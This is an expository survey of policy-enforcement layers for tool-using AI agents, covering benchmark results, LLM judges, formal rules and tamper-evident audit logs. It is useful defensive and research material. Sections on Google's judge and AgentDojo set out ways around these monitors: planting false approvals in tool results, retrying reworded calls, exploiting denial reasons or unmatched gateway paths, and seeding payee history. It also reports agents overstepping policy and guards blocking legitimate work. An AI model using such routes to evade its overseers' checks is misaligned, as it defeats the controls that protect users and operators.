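*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service representatives for an airline or a shop. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company, where the customer also has tools, such as the phone's airplane-mode switch, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

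The conversation can vary, but each script allows only one correct outcome under the policy. When the conversation ends, software compares the airline's or shop's database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. If the customer wanted a cancellation that the policy forbids, the correct final state still contains the booking.

Agents often succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next, so Yao and colleagues also measure consistency. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would all succeed is:

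pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*, and the benchmark averages the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five trials on a task has a pass^1 of 0.8, a pass^2 of 0.6 and a pass^5 of 0.

The score has two weaknesses. First, the simulated customer makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues put its error rate in the original retail tasks at 40%, including 12% critical errors. Second, an agent can break the policy and still pass, for instance by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. FORGE's developers found 17 retail runs in which an agent looked up products before verifying who the customer was, and 13 of them got full marks.

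### Forbidden changes that raise no error

Some of the benchmark's tools enforce the policy themselves. The retail cancellation tool checks that an order is still pending. If it isn't, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, and the agent can try something else. The airline's `cancel_reservation` checks only that the reservation exists. If the agent cancels a ticket that the policy makes non-cancellable, the tool reports success.

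The airline agent cannot undo that mistake, because none of its six tools that change the database reinstates a cancelled booking. Booking the same flights again would create a second reservation, and the database would still be wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, left the database wrong without any tool error. Blocking can raise task success because a check that refuses the call before it runs leaves the agent still able to reach the correct outcome.

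### Four hand-written checks

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks for the airline. Each is a small function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason:

| Check | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | cancelling a booking that the fare, timing, insurance or flown-flight rules protect |
| Baggage allowance | charging wrongly for bags, or removing them |
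| Passenger count | changing the number of passengers |
| Read before write | changing a record the agent has not looked at |

With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five runs of each of the 50 tasks. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the original runs, the share of tasks solved in all five runs (pass^5) rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose by five points, which could be due to chance.

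The cancellation check provided nearly all the benefit. The researchers compared each block with the correct solution to the task and found that all 161 of the cancellation check's blocks were right. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases because it blocked calls that the correct solution makes. The overall success rate alone gave no reason to remove the baggage check.

The cancellation check helped most when a customer lied to get a refund. Across several models and settings, agents solved that task 16 times out of 16 with the check and at most once without it, because the check uses the booking record rather than what the customer says.

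In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times. GPT-5.2 improved overall, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but did worse on three tasks where the checks fired. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the noise. The shop's tools already enforced most of the rules, and a bug in the added checks blocked corrected retries that the tools would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they had available when writing the checks, so the gain on unfamiliar requests might be smaller.

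### FORGE with stronger models

FORGE, which tracks what may have influenced each call, went through a larger trial. Its developers turned each policy into several dozen Datalog rules and ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times on every airline and retail task. The written policy stayed in the prompt throughout. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* gives these averages:

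| | Airline, without | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| pass^4 | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Mean time per run | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Mean cost per run | $0.257 | $0.266 | $0.256 | $0.261 |

The gain in task success from enforcement depends on how often a model attempts forbidden actions. GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, but FORGE blocked calls in only two of its 50 tasks and Gemini did better on those two, so blocking does not explain the drop.

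The same pattern holds across the three models. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 combinations of model and airline task, and success on those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117 combinations, success was 84.8% both with and without FORGE. This is good evidence that the blocks caused the improvement. The most common airline blocks stopped ineligible cancellations and bags that the customer had not asked for.

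### NOMOS: compiling the written policy

Someone had to write those rules or review a model's translation of them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate the job with less freedom for the model than the Cedar generator described earlier. The model never writes a rule from scratch. It picks from a fixed list of conditions, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`, for which people have already written the code. NOMOS then works in four steps:

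1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model goes through the clauses five times. For each one it proposes a condition from the list and the tools that the rule should guard.
3. Software checks the proposals against the tools' descriptions, repairs or discards faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five readings produced.
4. It writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

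The third step is needed because the proposals are often unusable. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools used for authentication, until the customer was authenticated. No conversation could have got past authentication under that rule. NOMOS can detect the deadlock from a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, and exempt those two tools.

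Other proposals referred to an argument that the tool doesn't have, or required the customer's approval for a simple lookup. Such faults affected 29 of 79 airline proposals and 7 of 53 retail ones. After repairs, voting and merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

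These checks show that a rule can function, but they don't show that it matches the policy. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but passengers on them can change cabin. One tool handles both changes, and NOMOS's rule blocks that tool for every basic economy booking, so it refuses legitimate upgrades. FORGE's rule tests whether the flights themselves are changing.

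To catch errors of meaning, NOMOS replays the rules over recorded runs in which an unguarded agent succeeded. It flags any rule that would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to some tool. This caught a rule for the telecom company that reversed the policy by forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 such requests. The replay did not flag the cabin rule.

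### What the NOMOS gate trusts

The gate keeps a record of facts and checks each of the agent's tool calls against it. New facts come only from tool results and the customer's messages, so if an injected instruction leads the agent to write that the customer has approved a transfer, the record does not change.

NOMOS's approval rules block a call until the record shows the customer's confirmation, so a missing fact leads to a refusal, as with Dogwood's share-sale rule. Each approval covers one attempted change, so retrying after a failure requires a new approval.

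Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model that also did the compiling. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, since counting with the enforced rules would have been circular:

| | Airline, without | Airline, with NOMOS | Retail, without | Retail, with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
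| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Many of the violations were changes made without a fresh confirmation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and most of the retail gain in the last row disappears. The gain in airline tasks passed is not statistically significant for single runs, but it is for two, three or four successes in a row. Retail success did not change significantly. An unconfirmed change that the customer wanted leaves the database correct, so preventing it does not raise the task score.

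The airline result needs a further caution because in nearly half of the tasks the agent's job is to refuse. With the gate, the agent made 116 changes instead of 353. Llama 3.3 70B, running under the same ten rules, made only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. An agent that never changed anything could score almost as well.

### ToolGuard and PolicyGuide

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring tasks where the agent must refuse a change separately from those where it must complete a permitted one. It compares three systems on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. ToolGuard (2025) has a language model write checking code for each tool and revise it until it passes generated tests. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by Kang and colleagues, has a model review each proposed change and explain what is missing. PolicyGuide,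 the paper's own system, follows the whole conversation.

| System | All tasks | Change forbidden | Change permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | 57.5% | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 77.5% | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard's code stopped more forbidden changes but halved the agent's success at permitted ones, even though the code had passed its own tests. This is the clearest case on these benchmarks of enforcement preventing useful work. ToolGuard still made the agent more consistent, raising pass^4 over all tasks from 46% to 52%.

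In PolicyGuide, a model first turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility, getting confirmation and making the change. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step for each open request, and prompts the agent to do it. Ordinary software stores the agent's place in the graph between turns.

This helped most in telecom, where success rose from 38.4% to 86.6%, while PolicyGuard reached only 40.6%. Over half of the telecom policy's requirements fix the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 in the airline policy. Many of those steps also happen on the customer's phone, so the agent may never make a tool call that a gate could check. The 38.4% starting point was unusually low, though. The best system on the public leaderboard already passed more than 98% of telecom tasks, which is why FORGE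 left telecom out.

PolicyGuide is expensive, adding 34 to 56 cents per task, and conversations take about five and a half times as long. It is also not a reference monitor, because it intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. An agent that repeats the call gets through. If the second model fails, PolicyGuide lets changes through unchecked.

### What an agent does after a refusal

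An agent that receives only "denied" can't tell whether the request is forbidden or premature. If the request is forbidden, the agent should turn the customer down. If it is premature, the agent should complete the missing step and try again. An agent that guesses wrong may repeat a call that will never be allowed or give up on a legitimate request.

An agent doesn't always recover from a refusal that names the rule. In one NOMOS run, a customer approved a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried, and the gate refused because the failed attempt had used up the approval. The refusal identified the rule and quoted the policy, so the agent only had to ask the customer again, but it blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a human.

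When FORGE refuses an action, it can also suggest what to do next. Agents went on to complete 52 of the 68 airline runs in which FORGE blocked something, and 108 of 131 such retail runs. PolicyGuide advises the agent before it makes a mistake, and the timing seems to matter. Pass^4 on permitted airline changes was 34.6% with the full system, 19.2% with no help, and 15.4% when Kang and colleagues removed the second model and put the same graph in the agent's prompt.

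None of these teams compared unexplained refusals with explained ones while keeping everything else the same. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the explanation rather than the block. Explanations are also a security risk, since a hijacked agent can use them to learn which condition it has to satisfy.

### From bookings to security-critical work

Blocking raised airline scores because forbidden changes made the result wrong. Data leaks usually don't affect the result. An agent can email a customer list to an attacker and still finish the report it was asked for, so preventing the leak doesn't raise task success, and blocking legitimate calls in the process lowers it.

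Yu and colleagues measured that loss on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark used to test FORGE and ActGov. AgentDojo has no company policy, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four environments and compiled it with NOMOS:

| Environment | Attack success, without | Attack success, with NOMOS | Utility, without | Utility, with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
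| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rules let the agent act only on recipients, links and files that the user named, though in banking they also allow payees already in the account's history. These rules work when the user asks to pay a particular person, but they fail when the user asks for a summary of an article that Bob posted, because the agent has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what an attacker would want it to do.

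Agents also recovered less often after a refusal on AgentDojo. Under FORGE's provenance policy, they completed 36 of the 151 unattacked runs that included a refusal (24%), compared with 76% in the airline trial. An airline agent that gets a refusal has usually made a mistake it can correct, whereas on AgentDojo the blocked call may be the one the task requires.

Real attackers also look for harmful actions the rules allow. When Kang and colleagues had manipulative customers press for forbidden airline changes, 20% of attempts succeeded against an unguarded agent and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. This is a clear improvement, but PolicyGuide is still too weak to be the only protection for a payment system. The NOMOS gate refused every transfer to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 banking runs the agent sent the injected payment to someone already in the victim's account history, which the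 policy permits. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that history by first sending the victim some money. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so the 0% result for banking does not cover this method.

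## Google's semantic governance policies: rules judged by a model

On AgentDojo, the NOMOS rules blocked most legitimate Slack tasks because they could not detect when a user's request implied permission to open a link. In November 2026, Google released a preview of semantic governance policies, which leave such decisions to a language model. Administrators write rules in ordinary English, and the model judges each proposed tool call before it runs.

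Google keeps the separate engine and enforcement point of policy as code but does not use a formal policy language. According to Google Cloud, the engine evaluates each rule as written instead of translating it. This avoids translation errors, such as the invented 50-record limit in the medical-records rules, but it also means there is no formal policy for a solver to analyse.

### What the judge reads

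Google's gateway intercepts the model's response on its way back to the agent. If the response contains a tool call, the gateway uses the agent's identity to find the rules that apply. It then sends the engine the proposed call, the user's prompt, the chat history, the rules and the descriptions of the available tools.

The judge compares the call with what the user asked for and with the company's rules. The first check is on by default and requires no written rules. If the call passes both checks, the agent receives the response unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces the response with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

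Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. It can find and open documents on the company's shared drive, send messages and delete drafts. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release, regardless of urgency or seniority. The judge reaches these verdicts:

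| Proposed call | Matches the user's request? | Complies with the rule? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | yes | yes | allow |
| Email the results to an outside investor and a personal Gmail address | yes | no | deny |
| Delete the drafts in a folder, as hidden text in a document instructs | no | yes | deny |

The judge has no information beyond its inputs, so Google advises administrators to put facts such as the earnings date in the agent's system instructions, which the judge also reads. If the company postpones its earnings release and nobody updates the date, the judge will apply the old one. The engine cuts off an individual tool's description after 750 characters and a parameter's after 300, so a warning at the end of a long description may never reach the judge.

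Access to the conversation can help, though. AgentCore's 90-day refund rule had to rely on the order date that the agent wrote in its tool call. If the agent had looked up the order earlier in the conversation, Google's judge could check the date in the tool call against the record.

### When the judge is unsure or unavailable

The judge can only answer ALLOW or DENY. Unlike a rule in *Agentao*, it cannot refer a doubtful call to a person. Google's sample log entry also has no field for confidence, so a call that the judge narrowly accepts looks the same as an obviously safe one.

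By default, the gateway returns an error if the engine fails or times out, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. If the operator sets `failOpen` to true, the response continues without a verdict. Google's setup instructions set `failOpen` to false.

That setting has no effect if the gateway never calls the judge. In the sample configuration, the gateway calls it only for requests whose path contains one of four patterns, which match the interfaces of the supported model providers. If a developer switched to an interface that matches none of them, the judge would receive nothing, and `failOpen: false` would not block anything because no call to the judge had failed. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lists an unmatched path among the causes of a missing verdict. The engine also doesn't support streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece. Meeting Anderson's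 requirement that a monitor run every time thus depends on how both the gateway and the agent are configured.

For each evaluation, the engine logs the overall verdict, a verdict and reason for each call, and the number of tokens (units of text) the judge used. The sample entry records that the judge allowed `process_refund` because the call matched the user's request and complied with a rule about the length of order IDs. It omits the refund amount, the order number and the version of the rule, so an auditor would have to find these elsewhere. The logged reason may not accurately explain the verdict, because a model generated it.

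### A rule that needs judgement

Suppose a company's rule is that its agent may send customers only what they ask for. A customer asks for last month's invoice, and the agent emails the invoice along with the customer's entire payment history. The customer is entitled to see both files, and a Cedar rule that compares the recipient with the logged-in customer allows the email. A limit of one attachment would block it, but would also stop the agent from sending three invoices when a customer asks for three. A language model can instead compare the attachments with the request.

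The deletion in Google's finance example is less clear-cut. FORGE could block it with a rule against deleting files after reading untrusted text. But that rule would also block the deletion if the user had asked the agent to read the document and delete the drafts it listed as obsolete. The judge can in principle distinguish a requested deletion from an unrequested one because it reads the user's request.

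The rule "Do not give medical advice" also needs judgement, because a sentence about taking a tablet twice a day may be advice or a translation of a label the user supplied. Google's judge evaluates only tool calls, so it would not catch a breach of this rule in a chat reply. The rule needs a filter on the model's output.

### A rule that code handles better

One of Google Cloud's examples is a rule against starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. In the first scenario, a user asks the agent to start a campaign, and the judge blocks the call because the conversation contains no approval. In the second, the user writes that a vice president has reviewed the campaign and approved its $50,000 budget. The judge treats this as documented approval and allows the call.

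Any user who types such a sentence could therefore start a campaign. Dogwood's rule for share sales avoids this weakness because it accepts approval only from the result of an approval tool. A company that uses Google's judge for this rule would need a similar source of approval, and would have to state in the rule that the user's statement is not enough.

Numerical limits also suit code better than a model's judgment. Google advises authors to write exact limits and use the names of the tool's parameters. It recommends a rule that allows cloud servers only in two named regions and for at most 72 hours, and warns against asking for a "reasonable" duration. Cedar could enforce the recommended rule exactly. A company could put such limits in formal rules and use the judge only for questions that need it. Google likewise presents the feature as supplementing, not replacing, access control and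 network security.

### How the judge can fail

The same call can receive different verdicts, as a Google engineer acknowledges in a statement quoted by Pogorelec. Suppose the judge denies a particular forbidden call 99% of the time and each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

This is about 18% for 20 attempts and 63% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a judge may refuse the same wording every time, but an agent can change the wording. By default, the denial includes the judge's reason, which could help a hijacked agent find a version that passes, but operators can replace the reason with a fixed message.

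Injected text can also mislead the judge. An ordinary agent's chat history includes the results of its tool calls, which may contain injected instructions. Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier in Auto Mode, and the second model in Chrome receives only a description of the action. Google's list of inputs for semantic governance does not exclude tool results. An attacker could plant a false statement that the user has already confirmed a deletion, which might deceive both the agent's model and the judge.

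Vague requests make the intent check harder. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a user tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". An email then instructs the agent to forward all incoming mail to an attacker. Forwarding everything is clearly suspicious, but the user might have wanted the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, and the request is too vague to tell.

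Nobody can prove how the judge will treat every possible request. A solver can compare two versions of a Cedar rule, but the company can only test an English rule on examples. Google's dry-run mode, like AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` mode, covers only the calls that agents make during the trial. Google warns against contradictory rules, such as different dollar limits for one tool and for the whole agent, but leaves rule authors to find them. If Google updated the judge, verdicts could change even though the company's version history showed no change to its rules.

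Google's documentation gives no error rates. Faisal (2026) says in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that a later post will test the feature on AgentDojo. Auto Mode, which also uses a model to judge actions, missed about 8% of attacks with its default rules in the Tether trials.

### Filters on text going in and out

Google's gateway also uses Model Armor to filter the text that enters and leaves a model. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, Model Armor inspects prompts and tool responses for prompt injections, leaks of sensitive data and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions). Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* also describes protection against harmful content and malware.

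A company may have to choose between this filter and the judge. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* explains that a gateway between users and an agent can have only one policy that inspects content, and recommends Model Armor as that policy. A gateway for the agent's outgoing traffic can have up to four policies, so it can run both. This gateway checks the agent's identity before sending content to either. It can also apply fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools or a ban on MCP's ready-made prompts, which AgentCore's gateway always allows.

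Some filters apply a policy that the developer supplies. An early example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in 2023. It reads a list of unsafe categories along with a conversation, classifies the user's message or the assistant's reply as safe or unsafe, and names any category the text violates. Developers can edit the list, but Meta trained Llama Guard on examples labelled with Meta's own categories.

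OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, goes further by reasoning about a policy the developer writes. A clinic could define medical advice in its own terms, include borderline examples, and change the definition without retraining the model. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Google's judge applies a similar approach to tool calls.

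### ToolGuardian: one policy applied in three ways

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compared a language model with two kinds of code by implementing the same policy in each:

- logic rules in Answer Set Programming, a language related to Datalog
- heuristics, meaning ordinary Python code with risk scores and hand-written checks
- instructions to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model

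All three received the same structured facts about a tool, such as whether it runs shell commands or contacts the network. In the paper's simplest example, a logic rule rejects a tool that does both:

```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

One trial tested whether each version would admit a tool before any agent used it. There were eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which had ordinary descriptions but hid behaviour such as sending documents to an outside server. The researchers added evidence in stages and measured accuracy after each:

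| Evidence available | Logic rules | Heuristics | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Also system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Also effects observed in a test run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Also source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

At the best stage, every version rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. However, tools admitted with restrictions count as accepted here, and the logic rules restricted all eight harmless tools.

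When given the source code, the logic rules caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller, which legitimately needs to run programs and capture the screen. The language model rejected it too. Ravindran and Deochake observe that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The logic rules will repeat this mistake whenever they are given the same facts, but a reviewer can find the rule responsible, add an exception and test the change.

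The other trial had 20 scenarios in which an agent used tools for a particular task. In one, the agent read records from a database and then updated a project on GitHub. Each action was acceptable alone, but together they could send the records outside the company. All three versions decided all 20 scenarios correctly. This is weak evidence that they would judge new situations correctly, because the researchers designed the rules and scenarios together.

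When Ravindran and Deochake then removed the explicit rules from the language model's prompt but left the facts, its accuracy fell to 75%. Their scores imply that 14 scenarios required a denial and six required permission, so the model wrongly blocked four of the six legitimate ones. A program that denied everything would have scored 70%. The heuristics also got worse without their rules about combinations of actions, letting through four harmful sequences. In this trial, having a complete policy mattered more than whether heuristics or a language model applied it.

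The language model used about 3,300 tokens per decision in these scenarios, or roughly 330 million for 100,000 tool calls. Google's sample log entry shows 1,859 tokens for one evaluation. Running the logic rules took very little computation by comparison, but people had to design the vocabulary, write the rules and exceptions, and check the results. The model also had an easier task than Google's judge, because it read structured facts instead of a conversation that might contain an attacker's text.

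### A classifier's score inside a formal rule

Amazon combines the two approaches in a feature called guardrails in policies, which turns a classifier's score into a condition in a formal rule. The following Cedar rule is illustrative. Its score field is invented, and runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning that the text looks more like a prompt injection:

```cedar
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
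    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
    context.input.amount <= 500 &&
    context.guardrail.injectionScore < 50
};
```

Write *a* for the amount and *s* for the score. If this is the only permit, every refund that the engine allows satisfies:

(*a* ≤ 500) ∧ (*s* < 50)

A solver can prove that no allowed refund exceeds 500 dollars, whatever the classifier's score, so an attacker who completely fools the classifier can still get at most 500 dollars per call. If Google's judge were the only control on the amount, an attacker who fooled it could get as large a refund as the tool would pay.

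The solver can also compare thresholds. If an employee raised the limit on the score from 50 to 70, the solver would report that the new rule is more permissive and might return an example that only the new rule would allow, such as a request with a score of 60. It could not determine how many real injections score 60. The company would have to measure that on labelled examples, then choose between missing more attacks and blocking more legitimate refunds.

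The guarantee depends on how the rule uses the score. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", a low score alone would permit a refund of any size. Moving the score into a separate `forbid` rule would keep the 500-dollar limit. But if the classifier failed and the score was missing, Cedar would skip the `forbid` rule because of the error, and the refund could go through without a check for injection. With the score in the `permit` rule, the same failure would block the refund.

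## Oathpost: proving afterwards what was decided

Suppose a customer disputes a refund that a shop's agent handled several months ago. To reconstruct what happened, an auditor would need the refund amount and the version of the rule, but Google's sample log entry omits both.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether a fuller record stays complete when the system that writes it fails. The system is Oathpost, which Shaw also built. Its client library asks a policy engine about each tool call, and the engine writes an audit record of each decision:

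| What the auditor needs | What Oathpost records |
|---|---|
| The request | the call's input and a unique operation ID |
| The rules in force | the policy version |
| How each rule turned out | a result for every rule |
| The decision | the policy's verdict and the verdict that took effect |
| Whether the action ran | nothing in the decision record |

The two verdicts can differ because Oathpost has an observing mode, similar to AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY`, in which a call that the policy forbids still runs.

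### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. A shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

The Act's record-keeping rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider (who puts the system on the market) and the deployer (who uses it) to monitor the system. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each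 use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

For other systems, the article does not mention policy versions, results for individual rules or protection against tampering. A log might therefore satisfy the article's wording without containing enough information for an auditor to explain a decision.

Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. If a dispute takes a year to surface, logs kept for only six months may already have been deleted.

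None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons are delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the rules.

It also exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For products, it lets the Commission relax the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well.

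### Three linked records

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually rewrite its old entries too. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value that changes if any part of the data changes. Oathpost keeps one chain for each customer organisation. Write *eᵢ* for the record at position *i* and *hᵢ* for its hash. Then:

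*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ JCS(*eᵢ*))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. JCS writes structured data in a fixed way, so the same record always produces the same bytes. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h₀*, and its records are numbered consecutively.

The following example has three refund decisions, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real ones, which have 64 characters:

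| Record | Contents | Input to the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund of 450 dollars, allow | *h₀* and record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | refund of 900 dollars, deny | 7c1e and record 2 | b05a |
| 3 | refund of 200 dollars, allow | b05a and record 3 | 42d9 |

If an employee changes "deny" to "allow" in record 2, a verifier that recomputes the hash from 7c1e and the altered record gets a value other than b05a and reports an error. If the employee also replaces b05a with the new value, record 2 passes, but the hash of record 3 no longer matches. Deleting record 2 breaks the same link and leaves a gap in the numbering.

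If record 3, the newest, disappears, records 1 and 2 still have consecutive numbers and correct hashes, so the verifier accepts the chain. Nothing in the remaining records shows that a third existed, whether a crash destroyed it or an employee deleted it.

The formula also contains no secret, so someone who controls the whole database could change record 2, recompute every later hash and produce a chain that verifies.

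### Checkpoints held by someone else

An outsider who knows the chain's earlier state can detect both the missing record and the rewritten chain. Oathpost periodically creates a signed checkpoint, which reduces a range of records to a single hash called a Merkle root. For three records, the software hashes each one, hashes the first two results together, and then hashes that value with the third record's hash. Changing or removing any of the records changes the root.

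If the shop sends an outside auditor a checkpoint covering all three records, it can no longer present a chain of two as complete, because two records cannot produce the same root. The signature prevents the shop from later denying that it issued the checkpoint. The tree also keeps proofs short. The shop needs only about ten hashes to show that one decision is among 1,000 records.

A checkpoint does not protect records written after it. In Shaw's exported chains, up to several hundred records at a time had no checkpoint yet, and a dishonest database administrator could have deleted them undetected. The study did not test sending checkpoints to an outsider. A checkpoint also cannot reveal a record that the database lost before the checkpoint existed, so preventing that loss depends on when the system saves each record.

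### Saving the record before answering

Oathpost's policy engine saves its record of a decision before it gives the answer. For each tool call, it takes these steps:

1. It checks that its policy version matches the one loaded in Open Policy Agent (OPA).
2. It reads counters, such as the number of recent calls, from a fast in-memory store called Redis.
3. It looks up the tool in a registry.
4. It evaluates the rules.
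5. It checks approvals, budgets, delegated permissions and emergency stops.
6. It adds the record to the hash chain in a PostgreSQL database and waits until the database confirms that the record is on disk.
7. It builds the answer and sends it.

If a step fails, the engine normally returns an error instead of a decision. A crash between steps 6 and 7 can leave a record of a decision that was never returned, but the engine should not be able to return a decision without recording it first.

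In step 4, the engine evaluates every rule twice, once in OPA and once in a separate Python evaluator. The two must agree on each rule's result, not just on the final verdict. Suppose the refund cap is 500 dollars and a bug makes one evaluator treat a refund of exactly 500 as too large. The results differ, so the engine returns an error, even if another rule would have denied the refund anyway.

Amazon's developers also compare two versions of Cedar, but they use random requests during testing. Oathpost makes the comparison on each live request, so it can catch a disagreement that no test produced. It cannot catch a badly written rule, because both evaluators would apply the same mistake. Oathpost also needs both evaluators running to make a decision. When Shaw shut down OPA, Oathpost stopped making decisions until OPA was running again.

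### Thirteen kinds of failure

Shaw ran the system 70 times for 75 seconds each, sending about 30 requests a second. Five of the runs had no fault. In each of the other 65, Shaw introduced one of 13 faults, such as crashing or freezing the database, cutting its network connection, filling its disk, or killing the policy engine.

A program outside Oathpost kept its own list of every request and the answer it received. After each run, it compared this list with the chain by operation ID, so it could detect missing final records even though the chain's own verifier would accept the chain without them. The table shows some of the conditions, each with 11,139 requests over five runs. The second column includes late decisions.

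| Fault | Decisions received | Errors returned | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Decisions over 2 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Disk full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy engine killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
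| Redis killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| **All 70 runs** | **125,112** | **29,166** | **1,668** | **287** | **4,548** |

Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and all of those decisions were in the chain. Every decision record had a matching request, and no request had two decision records. All 70 chains passed verification.

A result of zero could also mean that the checking program could not detect a loss. To rule this out, Shaw repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit, a PostgreSQL setting under which the database confirms a record before it is safely on disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that the client had received were missing from the chain, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, because the lost records were the newest. With the normal setting, the same crash lost no decisions in five runs.

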